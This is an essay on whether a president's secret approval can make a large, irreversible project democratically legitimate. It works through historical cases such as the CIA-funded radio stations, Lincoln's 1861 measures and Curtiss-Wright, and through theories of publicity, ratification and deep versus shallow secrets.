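# Whether Secret Presidential Approval Gives a World-Altering Project Democratic Legitimacy

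## What counts as secret approval, and what legitimacy means

Democracies sometimes approve very large projects without telling their citizens. Secret approval is a decision by the head of the executive, or someone acting for them, to permit a project while hiding its existence or content from the public. A world-altering project is one whose effects are very large, reach people who had no say in it, and are hard or impossible to undo; the atomic bomb is the usual example. Political philosophers and constitutional lawyers disagree about whether secret approval can make such a project democratically legitimate. When a private company does the work, a further question is whether the company can claim any of the legitimacy that the approval conferred.

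Two Cold War radio stations ran first under secret approval and then under public approval. On 13 September 1949, George Kennan, a State Department official, authorized Frank Wisner, who ran the government's covert operations office, to go ahead with an organization of Russian émigrés. Radio Liberty grew out of that project. The declassified papers in the Wilson Center's *Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty* show that the CIA oversaw and funded the station and its sister, Radio Free Europe, until 1971. Congress then publicly authorized continued assistance to both stations in the *Board for International Broadcasting Act of 1973*. The bill provided for audits by the Comptroller General, Congress's auditor, and authorized money for a single fiscal year, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 369*. The stations went on broadcasting much as before, but outsiders could now see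 the terms, object to them, and expect Congress to revisit them the next year.

### Legality, democratic legitimacy and perceived legitimacy

A decision is legal if it complies with the law in force, including the law's limits on who may decide. Democratic legitimacy is the standing a decision-maker has to decide for a people because those people authorized the decision-maker and can hold them to account. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision is legitimate, which can be mistaken.

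Scholars distinguish between being legitimate and seeming legitimate. The sociologist Max Weber used the word descriptively, calling a regime legitimate when the people living under it have a certain faith in it. Philosophers mostly use it normatively, for power or authority that meets some standard of acceptability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out both usages, and *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay on the same distinction, opens by asking why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should.

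Legality, democratic legitimacy and perceived legitimacy can each occur alone. A colonial governor who taxes a territory under powers granted by a distant parliament acts legally, but the people he taxes chose neither him nor the parliament and may reject the authority of both. A freely elected assembly that replaces a dictator's constitution without following its amendment rules has democratic legitimacy but breaks the law in force. If a false rumor convinces most people that someone rigged the vote, the assembly lacks perceived legitimacy too. Everyone may believe that a candidate who takes office on a secretly falsified count is legitimate, although he has no legal or democratic right to the office.

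The assembly example is somewhat contrived. In a working democracy, elected officials wrote or kept most of the limits on who may decide, so someone in office who breaks those limits usually overrides a democratic decision as well as a legal rule. Illegality is therefore strong evidence against democratic legitimacy, but legality is much weaker evidence for it, because the public may never have had a chance to judge a lawful decision.

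Secrecy also does something odd to perceived legitimacy. People cannot hold a belief about a decision they have never heard of, so what they have is a belief about the office-holder, or about a cover story. The radio stations had a cover story. Publicity campaigns made it seem that private money was all that kept them afloat, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Board for International Broadcasting*, and only in 1973 did a presidential commission under Milton Eisenhower officially recognize that this was a fiction. Donors who approved of a citizens' broadcaster were approving of something that did not exist. Nobody can infer from their donations whether they would have accepted a station run by the CIA. (Many of them might have.)

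Philosophers also disagree about where democratic legitimacy comes from. Pure proceduralists, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, hold that a decision is legitimate if a suitable democratic process produced it, whatever its results. Democratic instrumentalists look only at results. They see democracy as at best a means to just outcomes, so legitimacy does not require it if another procedure does better. Many philosophers combine the two views. A definition based on authorization and accountability is closer to the procedural view, while an instrumentalist would more readily accept a secret project that turned out well.

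There are good reasons to give results little weight when judging the project's legitimacy. John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected that utilitarian accounts of legitimacy will convince the people who stand to gain but contain no argument for those who stand to lose, and a world-altering project will probably have losers. Some philosophers ask whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing to act. But under secrecy, only insiders can judge whether the evidence is robust, and they are often the people who want the project.

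A legitimate decision need not be a good one. Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust. Philip Pettit holds that even a just social order is illegitimate if the state imposes it in the wrong way. Rawls, by contrast, thought just institutions were necessarily legitimate.

### Four things that "authorized" can mean

When someone defends a program by pointing out that the president authorized it, the word can cover four different facts.

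Permission from an official is a fact about what somebody said or signed. Kennan gave permission in 1949, and the memo proves it.

An official has the legal power to permit something only if a constitution, a statute or a valid delegation gave them the right to approve that kind of thing. A signed memo doesn't prove that they had this power. If a night watchman gives a visitor permission to enter a bank vault, the visitor may still be trespassing, because the watchman may not have the authority to allow it.

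A legislature consents by voting, and it matters what the members knew when they voted. The stations' early money came mainly from Congress through the CIA, according to RFE/RL's *Our History*. But a member who votes for an intelligence budget without knowing that it funds a radio station has consented to the budget and not to the station. Once the funding was public, members could decide about the stations themselves, and the stations narrowly survived. In June 1971 the CIA's acting director advised Radio Liberty's president to prepare for liquidation unless Congress acted (Cushman 1971, *Letter, R.E. Cushman, Jr., to Howland H. Sargeant*). Congress approved temporary funding at the last minute. Senator J. William Fulbright tried from 1971 to 1973 to shut both stations down (Kalbach 2001, *Senator J. William Fulbright's Attempted Suppression of Radio Free Europe*). He failed, but he knew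 what was being proposed and could oppose it.

Public consent is the hardest of the four to show for a secret program. Mokrosinska (2022) argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that democratic decisions need the citizens' authorization, and that citizens can neither consent to nor dissent from what the state keeps them from knowing. One reply appeals to hypothetical consent. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* finds this appeal implicit in the political theorist Dennis Thompson's suggestion that some policies that publicity would ruin may be ones to which citizens "would consent if they had the opportunity".

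The philosopher John Simmons argues that appeals to hypothetical consent confuse showing that an arrangement is morally defensible with showing that it has legitimacy over particular people, which only their actual consent can do. Few existing states would meet this standard, so one need not accept it whole. A narrower and more defensible objection is that, under secrecy, the official who predicts that citizens would have agreed is often the one who wants to go ahead. A more promising defense of secret approval is that the public can openly accept rules for keeping secrets without learning each secret, an idea called second-order publicity.

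Someone defending a secret program can treat the president's signature as proof of legal power, then infer that Congress consented because it passed a related law or budget, and that the people consented because they elected everyone involved. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

### Whom a government can keep in the dark

Under the U.S. Constitution, Congress makes the laws, approves spending and declares war, while the president carries out the laws, commands the armed forces, and signs or vetoes the bills that Congress passes. In 1974, for example, Congress passed a bill authorizing $49,990,000 for the radio stations and their supervising board. The bill still went to the president, and the Office of Management and Budget recommended in *Enrolled Bill S. 3190* (1974) that he approve it.

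Voters can't punish or reward a project that is hidden from them. They also can't debate it beforehand, when debate is most useful. As Mokrosinska points out, people often disagree about whether a situation is a real emergency and how much secrecy it calls for, and those who approve a secret program decide both questions without the public.

Legislators who do not know about a project cannot cut its budget, forbid it by statute, or call its managers to a hearing. Hiding it from them therefore removes a stronger check than the public has between elections, because a legislature can stop a project while it is still running.

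Courts can rule on whether a program is legal only if somebody brings a case, and people can't sue over a program they have never heard of. Even those who know about it may be unable to get the evidence. In the 1953 Reynolds case, over the crash of an Air Force plane, the Supreme Court let the government withhold the accident report without the justices reading it first. The historian of science Peter Galison blames the precedent for shifting control of information to the executive and away from the courts, Congress, the press and the public. He thinks judges should read such material in private, as they already do with other confidential evidence.

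A president can also keep most of the executive branch in the dark, although from outside the branch looks like a single body. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, they probably share a background, a set of goals and a habit of concealment. Now suppose that several Justice Department lawyers learn of the plot. Their main job is to enforce the law, which prohibits assassinating foreign leaders, so they would probably object and, if they could not stop the plot themselves, take the argument to other officials. The plot is then much less likely to go ahead, even though the public still knows nothing. This prediction fails if the lawyers who hear of the plot are the ones least inclined to object.

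Even an open vote in Congress does not consult people abroad. Pozen notes that under customary law and democratic theory, a government owes foreigners less information than it owes its own citizens. That seems fair enough for most secrets, but it leaves a large gap in the legitimacy of a project that changes lives everywhere, and publicity at home does not close that gap.

### The questions to put to each case

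The same five questions apply to every secret program, from wartime weapons to surveillance:

- Who approved it?
- Under what law?
- Who else knew?
- Who could have stopped it?
- What followed disclosure?

The question of who approved the project includes the person's name and office, and what they understood the project to be. An approval covers only what the approver understood they were approving, so a president who agreed to a study has not thereby agreed to what came out of it. The legal question is whether the person who signed had the power to do so, and whether anyone outside the government could read the legal rule the approval relied on, or the official interpretation of that rule.

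Whether others knew a secret is usually a matter of degree. Pozen measures the depth of a state secret by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out. The answer can also depend on how broadly one describes the secret. In wartime everyone assumes that the government is developing weapons, but hardly anyone may suspect an atomic bomb. Private suspicion is also very different from public debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) distinguishes between general knowledge, where each person knows or could know something; mutual knowledge, where each also knows that the others know it; and critical discussion. According to Kalbach, many in Washington might have guessed for several years that the CIA was paying for the radio stations. Congress began debating it only in 1971.

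Stopping a project requires both knowing about it and having the power to act. A legislator briefed in confidence, who may not discuss the program or force a vote on it, can do little to stop it. A committee that controls the budget cannot use that power against a program it has never heard of. Counting everyone who knew, or everyone who had a vote, as a check therefore overstates how well the approval was supervised.

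Disclosure gives the people who were left out their first chance to respond. They ratify the act if they were entitled to approve it beforehand and approve it now, knowing the material facts. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, Mokrosinska takes the term "vindication" from the philosopher David Owen. An act is vindicated if, all things considered, there is no reason to regret it despite its moral costs. On Owen's account, vindication does not justify the act retrospectively, so a public can be glad that officials did something they had no authority to do. Ratification comes closer to supplying the missing consent, though it comes after the public has lost the chance to prevent the act. The 1973 radio act shows how hard it can be to tell whether ratification has happened. Congress knew by then who had been paying for the stations and voted to continue assistance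 to them, but that vote did not clearly approve the way the program began.

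## The argument that an elected president's approval is enough

Defenders of secret approval can argue that the election itself makes it democratic. Voters choose a president knowing that some presidential decisions will be secret, and the office exists partly so that somebody can make those decisions. So when a president approves a secret project within the powers of the office, the voters have in effect approved it indirectly. Similarly, an investor who gives a broker discretion over her savings is bound by his trades even if she never hears about most of them.

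This argument has an advantage over appeals to what citizens would have agreed to, because it relies on an election that really happened. Its defenders also do not need to show that the public would have liked the project.

Mokrosinska gave this argument a philosophical basis in *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018). Philosophers call authority "content-independent" when a decision binds people because of who made it and how, regardless of what it requires. For example, a tax binds even people who think it is too high. Mokrosinska argues that if citizens authorize the procedure and not the content of each decision, a decision can have their authority even if they don't know its content. She was answering Christopher Kutz, who thinks secrecy undermines a government's right to rule. In her view, citizens need to know a policy's pedigree, meaning which body made it and by what process,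 but not its details.

But she requires the decision to stay within the substantive and procedural bounds that citizens have reason to accept. Her defense also excludes deep secrets, whose existence is itself hidden, because nobody can demand an account of a program they don't suspect. Even this careful version of the argument therefore doesn't cover the biggest cases, such as the Manhattan Project, which she gives as an example of a deep secret without democratic authority.

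### What Locke, Hamilton and Jay were defending

The philosopher John Locke gave the classic account of executive discretion in the *Second Treatise* (1690). He called it prerogative, a power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law and sometimes even against it". He thought rulers needed it because legislatures are not always sitting, are too large to act quickly, and cannot foresee everything. For example, the law protects an innocent man's house, but somebody may have to pull it down to stop a fire from spreading. Locke argued that a ruler who does this takes nothing from the people, because prerogative is only their permission for such acts and their acquiescence afterwards.

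A president who approves a project in an emergency could claim to be doing what Locke expected. But Locke defends discretion because legislatures can be too slow and laws can't foresee every emergency. His chapter on prerogative doesn't defend hiding what the ruler has done, and his example of pulling down a house to stop a fire is an act the neighbors can see. He also expected discretion where the law is silent to last only "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled". A modern Congress sits for much of the year, so a president can usually consult it within weeks. The need to start quickly doesn't justify keeping legislators ignorant for the years a large project takes.

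Alexander Hamilton, in *The Federalist 70* (1788), listed "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" as qualities that one person shows more than a group does, and he wanted a single president partly for that reason. Defenders of secret approval less often quote his second argument, that the public can watch one person more easily than several. Members of an executive council blame one another until nobody can tell who was at fault, whereas a single president has no colleagues to blame. A secret project weakens both of the safeguards that Hamilton said the people have against abuse of delegated power: the restraint of public opinion and the opportunity to discover misconduct.

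A defender could reply that Hamilton wanted blame to be traceable but did not require it to be immediate, and that a signed approval shows who was responsible once the archive opens. That is a fair reading, but the defense then depends on disclosure while somebody can still answer for the decision. Knowing that the president had consulted a few trusted advisers would not have reassured Hamilton either. He thought a council of six to a dozen people was small enough for an artful leader to unite in a common scheme, and more dangerous than one person acting alone.

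John Jay made a practical case for secrecy in *The Federalist 64* (1788). He wrote that some informants would trust the president to keep a secret, but not the Senate, and still less a large popular assembly. He concluded that the president should be free to manage "the business of intelligence". Stephen Knott, in his introduction to the essay, thinks Jay had more than traditional diplomacy in mind.

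Jay also supported the idea that voters can delegate the power to bind them. He pointed out that lawful acts of executives and judges are as binding as statutes, and that the people may properly give treaty-making to a body other than the legislature. He expected presidents to be people whose character the country had had time to judge. But he trusted select electors to choose such people, because he thought party zeal often misled the public when it voted directly.

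Jay wanted only limited secrecy. He wrote that the matters that usually need the most secrecy are "preparatory and auxiliary measures", which are important only because they help a negotiation reach its goal. The treaty itself still needed the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Jay also observed that a treaty is a bargain, which one side cannot cancel by itself. The arrangement he defended therefore let the president handle the preliminaries alone but required wide consent for the step that was hard to reverse. Secretly commissioning a study of a new weapon fits this pattern reasonably well, but secretly building and using the weapon does not.

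### The Curtiss-Wright opinion

Lawyers for the executive branch can also cite a more recent text, the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). In May 1934 Congress passed a resolution allowing the president to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were fighting over the Chaco region, and Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed the ban the same day. Prosecutors later accused Curtiss-Wright and others of conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia. The defendants argued that Congress had unlawfully given its lawmaking power to the president.

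The Court upheld the resolution, but Justice George Sutherland's opinion went well beyond it. He called the president the country's "sole organ" in foreign affairs and said this power does not require an act of Congress. He added that presidents have confidential sources, that it may be highly necessary to keep what those sources report secret, and that George Washington had rightly refused to give the House of Representatives the papers on negotiating the Jay Treaty with Britain. Presidential administrations have regularly relied on this language, according to the National Constitution Center's *Constitution Check*.

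The ban at issue in 1936 was public. Congress had authorized it in a resolution, and Roosevelt had imposed it by proclamation. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), government lawyers quoted the "sole organ" passage to support broad presidential power over foreign affairs. The Supreme Court replied that the description "was not necessary to the holding" in 1936, because that case concerned an action Congress had authorized, and that the legislature makes the law in foreign affairs as it does at home. Justice Robert Jackson had earlier sorted claims of presidential power by whether Congress had authorized, ignored or forbidden the action. Washington's refusal is also a weak precedent for secret presidential approval, because he withheld papers from the House while defending the Constitution's choice to share treaty-making with the smaller Senate.

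The 1936 remarks still carry some weight. *Zivotofsky* itself gave the president exclusive power to recognize foreign governments, and Galbraith (2015), in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry and the Balance of Power*, thinks the opinion as a whole suggests that the remarks remain influential. That helps a president who wants to keep a negotiation confidential much more than one who wants to build something at home without telling Congress.

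### What a vote for a president can cover

Voters cannot judge a project that is hidden from them, and a second-term president will not face them again anyway. The defender replies that voters use elections both to grant power in advance and to judge how its last holder used it, and that they can grant power without knowing about particular decisions.

An elected president's approval does provide authorization, and that is enough for many ordinary secrets. But democratic legitimacy also depends on accountability, which this argument does not address. Mokrosinska makes a similar point about brokers. A broker who ruins his client cannot say that what he did with her money was his private business. Voters who eventually learn the truth can sometimes punish the president's party, as a defender may point out. But the executive usually has a lot of influence over when the secret comes out, and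 the project may be complete by then.

A related objection is that a general mandate may not cover an act that no candidate mentioned. Each voter casts one ballot for many policies at once, so the result doesn't show what people thought about any single policy, let alone one missing from the campaign. Defenders can reply that voters choose whose judgment to trust, because nobody can list in advance everything a president will have to decide. For example, a president clearly has authority to send help after an earthquake, even though no candidate campaigned on how to respond to it.

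The earthquake example works because everyone knows that disaster relief is part of the job. An investor likewise knows that her broker will buy shares she hasn't heard of. But if he mortgages her house to pay for them, she can fairly object that his discretion covered only her savings. The larger and more permanent a project is, the more specific the authority behind it should be. The exact limit of a president's general mandate is unclear, and when a project is secret, the president alone decides where that limit is.

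Locke's account also requires somebody to judge how the ruler uses prerogative. He admitted that between an executive and a legislature that can meet only when the executive calls it, there is "no judge on earth". The people keep the final judgment, which in the extreme case means a right to resist. This did not worry him much, because he thought the people would notice how prerogative was being used. He wrote that the English had let their best princes stretch the law because they saw that those princes generally acted for the public good.

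Citizens can tell whether the country is safer or richer without knowing what made it so, but they can't credit or blame a secret decision for a result they can't connect to it. Locke also saw a danger in judging rulers by results. He quoted a saying that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to the people's liberties, because worse successors treated the good princes' departures from the law as precedents. If the original act was secret, the successors may be able to read the record of it while the public still can't.

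### Lincoln's measures of 1861

Abraham Lincoln's first months in office are the standard American example of approval after the fact. The Civil War began in April 1861 while Congress was out of session. Lincoln called out the militia, blockaded southern ports, enlarged the army and navy, and allowed his commanding general to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. He summoned Congress to meet on 4 July. In his message that day, he said he had taken some of these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that Congress would ratify them. He also claimed that everything he had done was within Congress's constitutional power.

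In August 1861 Congress approved Lincoln's orders concerning the army, navy, militia and volunteers as if it had authorized them beforehand. The approval was part of a bill that raised soldiers' pay, which was awkward to vote against in wartime. But a Senate resolution that would have explicitly approved the suspension of habeas corpus never passed, and Congress did not legislate on the subject until 1863. This suggests members could still withhold approval from something they disliked.

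Lincoln's case gives little support to secret approval, since most of what he did was public from the start. The exception came in April 1861, when he had the Treasury advance two million dollars to three private citizens in New York to pay for military needs, because he believed government departments were full of disloyal people. He explained this to Congress thirteen months later, in May 1862, after the House had censured his former secretary of war over related spending. By contrast, legislators could ratify the blockade, which was public, while it was still going on.

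Lincoln also showed that a president can ask Congress first when there is time. In December 1861 he wanted to recognize Haiti and Liberia, but told Congress he was unwilling to start such a policy without its approval, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Zivotofsky*. Congress agreed the following year and paid for diplomatic representatives.

### Gross's proposal to break the law openly

The legal scholar Oren Gross turned this kind of episode into a general proposal in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He worried that when lawyers stretch the law to fit an emergency, governments come to treat extraordinary powers as normal and claim more of them, people get used to them, and court rulings made in the crisis remain as precedents. Gross would rather leave the law unchanged and let officials break it when they believe a grave threat requires it, provided they openly admit what they have done. The public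 then decides whether to approve the act or hold them responsible, which it can do through a statute, a pardon, a prosecution or an election.

Critics have accused Gross of embracing lawlessness. In a later chapter, *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility*, he stresses that officials who act outside the law must accept the possible consequences. This personal risk is meant to make them hesitate, but it does so only if they expect to disclose what they did, and the officials with most to fear from the public's verdict have the strongest reason to stay silent. Gross permits officials to act outside the law only if they disclose it, so a president who approves a project and keeps it hidden has not met his condition.

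A further problem is that Congress cannot ratify anything on behalf of people abroad. *Legality and Morality in International Law* (2019) applies Gross's model to states that break international law in emergencies. When a state admits that it acted unlawfully, other governments can at least judge the act. But many of those governments don't represent their own people, and no existing body could ratify a project for everyone it affects.

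### When later approval counts

Under agency law, a client can ratify a deal that her broker had no authority to make, but ordinarily only if she knows the material facts at the time. The same condition makes sense for legislatures and voters. If members of Congress learn that a program exists but not what it does, they have ratified at most the part they know about. The problem is worse when Congress renews a statute that a secret program relies on, because some members may not know how officials interpret the words they are voting for.

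The people ratifying must also have a real power to refuse, meaning that their refusal would have some effect, such as ending the project, exposing officials to punishment or requiring the government to compensate those it harmed. If Congress learns of a war after the fighting has begun, it cannot refuse further money without endangering the troops, so its vote to fund them is poor evidence that it approves of the war.

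Even valid ratification may not remove every objection to the original decision. In the *Prize Cases* of 1863, owners of ships and cargo that the navy had seized under Lincoln's blockade challenged the seizures. Five justices upheld the blockade and said that Congress's later approval would have cured any defect in the president's authority. Four dissented, arguing that no later statute could validate captures that were unlawful when the navy made them. Their argument has some force outside court too, because a legislature can forgive a president for deciding without it but can less clearly waive the complaints of the people the decision harmed.

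Congress has much less to ratify when an act can't be undone. Imagine that a president secretly approves the release of an engineered insect that wipes out a disease-carrying species across a continent, and tells Congress five years later. Congress can still legitimately decide whether to punish or pardon the officials, compensate farmers, fund monitoring and change the rules for next time. But it can no longer decide whether to release the insect, so a vote to approve the release would mostly be a judgment of the president.

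Someone might object that people often sensibly endorse irreversible things. A patient who wakes up after emergency surgery can be grateful for it, and her gratitude shows that she has no complaint. But it did not give the surgeon permission, because he would have operated whatever she said later. His permission came from a public rule about unconscious patients, which people could debate before any of them needed it. A president has a better claim to act alone under such a rule than on a prediction that the country will be grateful.

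Gratitude is also easier to get after a project has changed the world. Some of the people it harmed may be dead, and many of those voting on it will have grown up with its benefits and can hardly imagine the world without it.

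## When democratic theory permits secrets

Several political philosophers think a public rule can permit state secrets, much as a public rule lets a surgeon operate on an unconscious patient. This idea improves on a test for secret policies that Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795.

### Kant's publicity principle

Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. He imagined a large state, divided by the territory of a smaller one, that acts on the principle of absorbing small neighbors that are in its way. He thought the large state could not announce this principle, because small states would unite against it or other powers would compete for the territory. He took this as a sign that the principle was unjust.

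The test applies to the maxim behind an act, so the act itself can sometimes be secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state planning an operation against the local mafia. If the police announced the date, the gangsters would hide that day, but the police can announce that they sometimes raid criminal gangs without warning. Similarly, an agency sometimes answers a freedom-of-information request by refusing to confirm or deny that the document exists, which American lawyers call a Glomar response. The person asking learns nothing about the document, but a legislature can openly debate when agencies may answer this way.

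The result therefore depends heavily on how an official words the maxim. Almost any program passes if she describes it as defending the country, but including the time and place would make almost any surprise operation fail.

A maxim that fails Kant's test is wrong, but passing the test also doesn't show that it is right. Kant noted that a ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will execute rebels, because the announcement doesn't weaken him. By the same logic, the encyclopedia notes, the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims he can publish. A government that could safely reveal a policy may just be too powerful to worry about objections.

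Finally, the test is hypothetical. Kant had an ideal, rational public in mind, so an official can apply the test alone and disclose nothing. If she concludes that reasonable people would accept her program, she still hasn't heard from any of them, and one of them might know something she doesn't. The philosopher David Luban suggested that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they will face it.

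Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, took nearly the opposite view from Kant. He argued in 1874 that it may be right to do some things in secret that would be wrong in the open. For example, a few useful lies might do no harm, but if everyone openly accepted lying, the general feeling against it would decay. Sidgwick added that this opinion should itself stay comparatively secret. Even if his view is sound as ethics, it can't show that citizens authorized a government's secrets, because officials who followed it would hide even the policy of keeping them.

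### Thompson's dilemma

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Thompson described a conflict within democracy itself. Citizens need publicity to hold officials to account, but some policies that citizens want can only work in secret. Officials can't ask the public to approve such a policy without defeating it. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) quotes Thompson's statement that people "cannot evaluate some policies and processes because the act of evaluating defeats the policy". Thompson compared this problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics.

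Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, for example, American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. If the government had published them, citizens would have understood that week's situation better. But Japan would probably have changed its codes, leaving both citizens and the government less informed in the following weeks.

Officials often respond to this conflict by appealing to necessity. As Mokrosinska explained on the Blog of the APA, this appeal needs a threshold. Officials must respect accountability until the threat is grave enough for security to take priority. But the officials who want a secret program usually judge for themselves whether the threat is that grave, and Chinen gives reasons to discount many of their claims. Adversaries often know in general how intelligence agencies work, and protecting a source is only as important as the information it provides, which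 may have little influence on policy.

Thompson considered two ways of softening the conflict. One is to keep the secret for a limited time. For example, election officials hold back results until the polls close so that early results don't influence late voters. The delay lasts a few hours and barely harms the public. Delay works much less well when the public needs the information to stop something. Pozen would still call an assassination plot a deep secret if everybody learned of it right after the killing, because by then nobody could influence the decision.

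The other way is to reveal part of the secret. A government can say that it pays informants inside drug gangs without naming them. This fails when even a general description gives the secret away. If a government admits that it has bribed a minister in a neighboring country's small cabinet, the minister will soon be found out.

Partial disclosure also lets officials choose which part to reveal. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Bush administration argued publicly, based partly on classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had links to the terrorists who had attacked the United States. Chinen recounts that Americans debated these claims vigorously and that both turned out to be false. Citizens could form an opinion about the war from what they had been told, but they couldn't check the evidence.

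Officials may abuse delayed or partial disclosure if they alone decide how long to wait and how much to reveal. Thompson also proposed that the public take part in those decisions.

### Second-order publicity

Second-order publicity means that the public debates and decides the rules for when officials may keep particular secrets, while the secrets themselves stay hidden. An informant's name is a first-order secret. The rule that lets police conceal informants' names is second-order, and citizens can debate it without learning any of the names. Unlike Kant's test, second-order publicity requires an actual debate.

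Suppose a city council member proposes that police patrol in unmarked cars to catch dangerous drivers. At a public meeting, some residents worry that criminals will pretend to be officers, and others worry that police will use the cars to harass people in poor neighborhoods. The council passes a rule that addresses both concerns. Only the police chief may assign the cars, and only for traffic offenses. Officers must be in uniform when they stop someone, and every year the department must publish how many drivers it stopped in each neighborhood.

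A month later, nobody outside the department knows which gray sedan is a police car, and the policy would fail if they did. But every driver knows that such cars exist and what they are for. A driver who thinks an officer broke the rule can go to court, a newspaper can compare the yearly figures, and voters can elect a council that will repeal the rule.

The rule also has limits. If the chief uses one of the cars to follow a council member who wants to cut his budget, he can't defend himself by citing the council's vote. The council approved the cars to enforce traffic laws, and spying on a politician is a different activity, even with the same car and officers.

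Pozen describes this arrangement in three stages. The public first decides how much transparency to give up. Officials then act without the public knowing whether it would approve, and the public evaluates the results later. In the city, these stages are the council's vote, the patrols and the yearly report.

Freedom-of-information laws apply the same idea to a whole government. People disagree about which information citizens need, so somebody has to draw the line. According to *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), a legislature that gives citizens a right to some documents also creates a class of documents that the state may withhold. A legislature makes such laws in public, and they can bind even intelligence services, so there is less reason for suspicion when the state decides how much its citizens may know about it. In Serbia, the official in charge of information rights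 ordered the intelligence agency to give classified information to a Belgrade organization. The agency refused, and in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that its refusal violated the organization's right to receive information.

The United States has similar rules. A published executive order governs how documents are classified, and a statute on covert action requires the president to make a written determination and notify Congress.

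Making a rule in advance also reduces the temptation to judge secrecy by who benefits, because citizens don't yet know which side the rule will embarrass. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, observes that people tend to give officials they like more room to act in private and to demand openness from officials they dislike. In 2016 the FBI published records of its investigation into Hillary Clinton, and its director said the public deserved the details in a case of "intense public interest". Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked why this standard didn't also cover the FBI's files on the 2008 financial crisis.

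### Deep and shallow secrets

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction between deep and shallow secrets in 1988, mainly to analyze disputes between private parties. Pozen illustrates it with an employee whose boss has held a closed-door meeting about her performance. The discussion is a shallow secret if she knows about the meeting but not what was said, and a deep secret if she doesn't know the meeting happened.

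Amy Gutmann and Thompson applied the distinction to governments in 1996. They call a secret shallow if citizens know that officials are withholding something but not what, and deep if officials also hide the fact that they are withholding anything. Citizens can challenge officials who keep a shallow secret, but they are at the mercy of officials who keep a deep one.

Pozen treats the depth of a government secret as a matter of degree, so his definitions of deep and shallow describe the two ends of a scale. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence from both the public and other officials, so that outsiders can't learn about it, check it or influence it. It is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that officials are withholding relevant information and have some ability to estimate what it is.

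Second-order publicity depends on citizens having this kind of notice. Americans expect their government to spy on foreign terrorists with undercover agents, so they can debate rules for doing so, but they can't debate rules for an activity they have never imagined. They also can't use most of the usual tools for getting information about it. Anyone filing a freedom-of-information request, for example, has to describe the records they want.

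Pozen argues that deep secrets would not be legitimate even if the public voted to let the president keep them. Citizens who accept unmarked police cars grant a limited power and keep the means to take it back. But if they authorize secrets that nobody else can discover or check, they give up self-rule on those matters. Pozen compares this to voting to give up the right to vote.

This argument seems right for a general license, but it doesn't mean that citizens must know about every item officials are hiding. The public may not know about a particular undercover officer, but it knows that the police employ them. People need fair notice of the kind of activity involved. Gutmann and Thompson give the example of the American government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. People knew that the government was keeping military secrets, but this gave them no reason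 to expect such experiments.

Pozen also considers a case in which deep secrecy looks sensible. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, discovers a new virus and doesn't yet know how dangerous it is. Even a vague announcement could cause panic and stigmatize people who are ill. The agency follows an unpublished procedure and says nothing, and the virus turns out to be harmless.

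In that case, silence had good results. But the experts' knowledge of viruses gives them no special ability to decide how much risk of panic to accept to give people a chance to protect themselves. The agency also didn't need to hide the procedure. Congress could openly debate a rule letting the agency withhold news of an unexplained outbreak for a few days, provided it told the White House and certain legislators at once. The agency could then keep most of the benefits of silence, and nobody would later discover that it had been following a secret procedure.

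If officials can't tell outsiders that a policy exists, Pozen thinks their silence is less objectionable when they have clear legal authority, face a crisis, pursue narrow and uncontroversial aims, and would cause severe harm by disclosing the policy. They should also admit what they did as fully and quickly as possible afterwards. A world-altering project is unlikely to have narrow and uncontroversial aims, even if it meets the other conditions.

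A shallow secret isn't necessarily legitimate, though. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, points out that officials can use shallow secrets to hide illegal conduct. For example, citizens may know that their government holds prisoners abroad without knowing that guards are beating them.

### Who watches the overseers

If the public can't see the secrets, somebody else has to check that officials follow the rules. The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that such oversight solves the problem. He argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that uninformed voters can't oversee officials, and in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) he extends the worry to the judges and legislators who review secrets. They must do much of this work in secret, so the public can't easily tell a diligent overseer from one who approves everything.

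For example, a special American court reviews surveillance requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. When Pozen wrote in 2010, the public was guaranteed only aggregate statistics about the act's use. They showed that the court approved nearly every request, and many commentators called the court a rubber stamp. But the government's lawyers might have been submitting only well-prepared requests, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether they were.

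One reply is that overseers can be useful without being especially trustworthy, provided they have reasons to expose one another. Pozen notes that Congress contains rival parties, and each gains by revealing the other's abuses. The executive branch has no such built-in opposition. In *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, Stirnimann sets a lower minimum by requiring that at least one reviewer have no affiliation with the authority hiding the information. A rule can also require overseers to publish how often they refused a request or found a violation. These measures help, but the public still has to take a good deal on trust.

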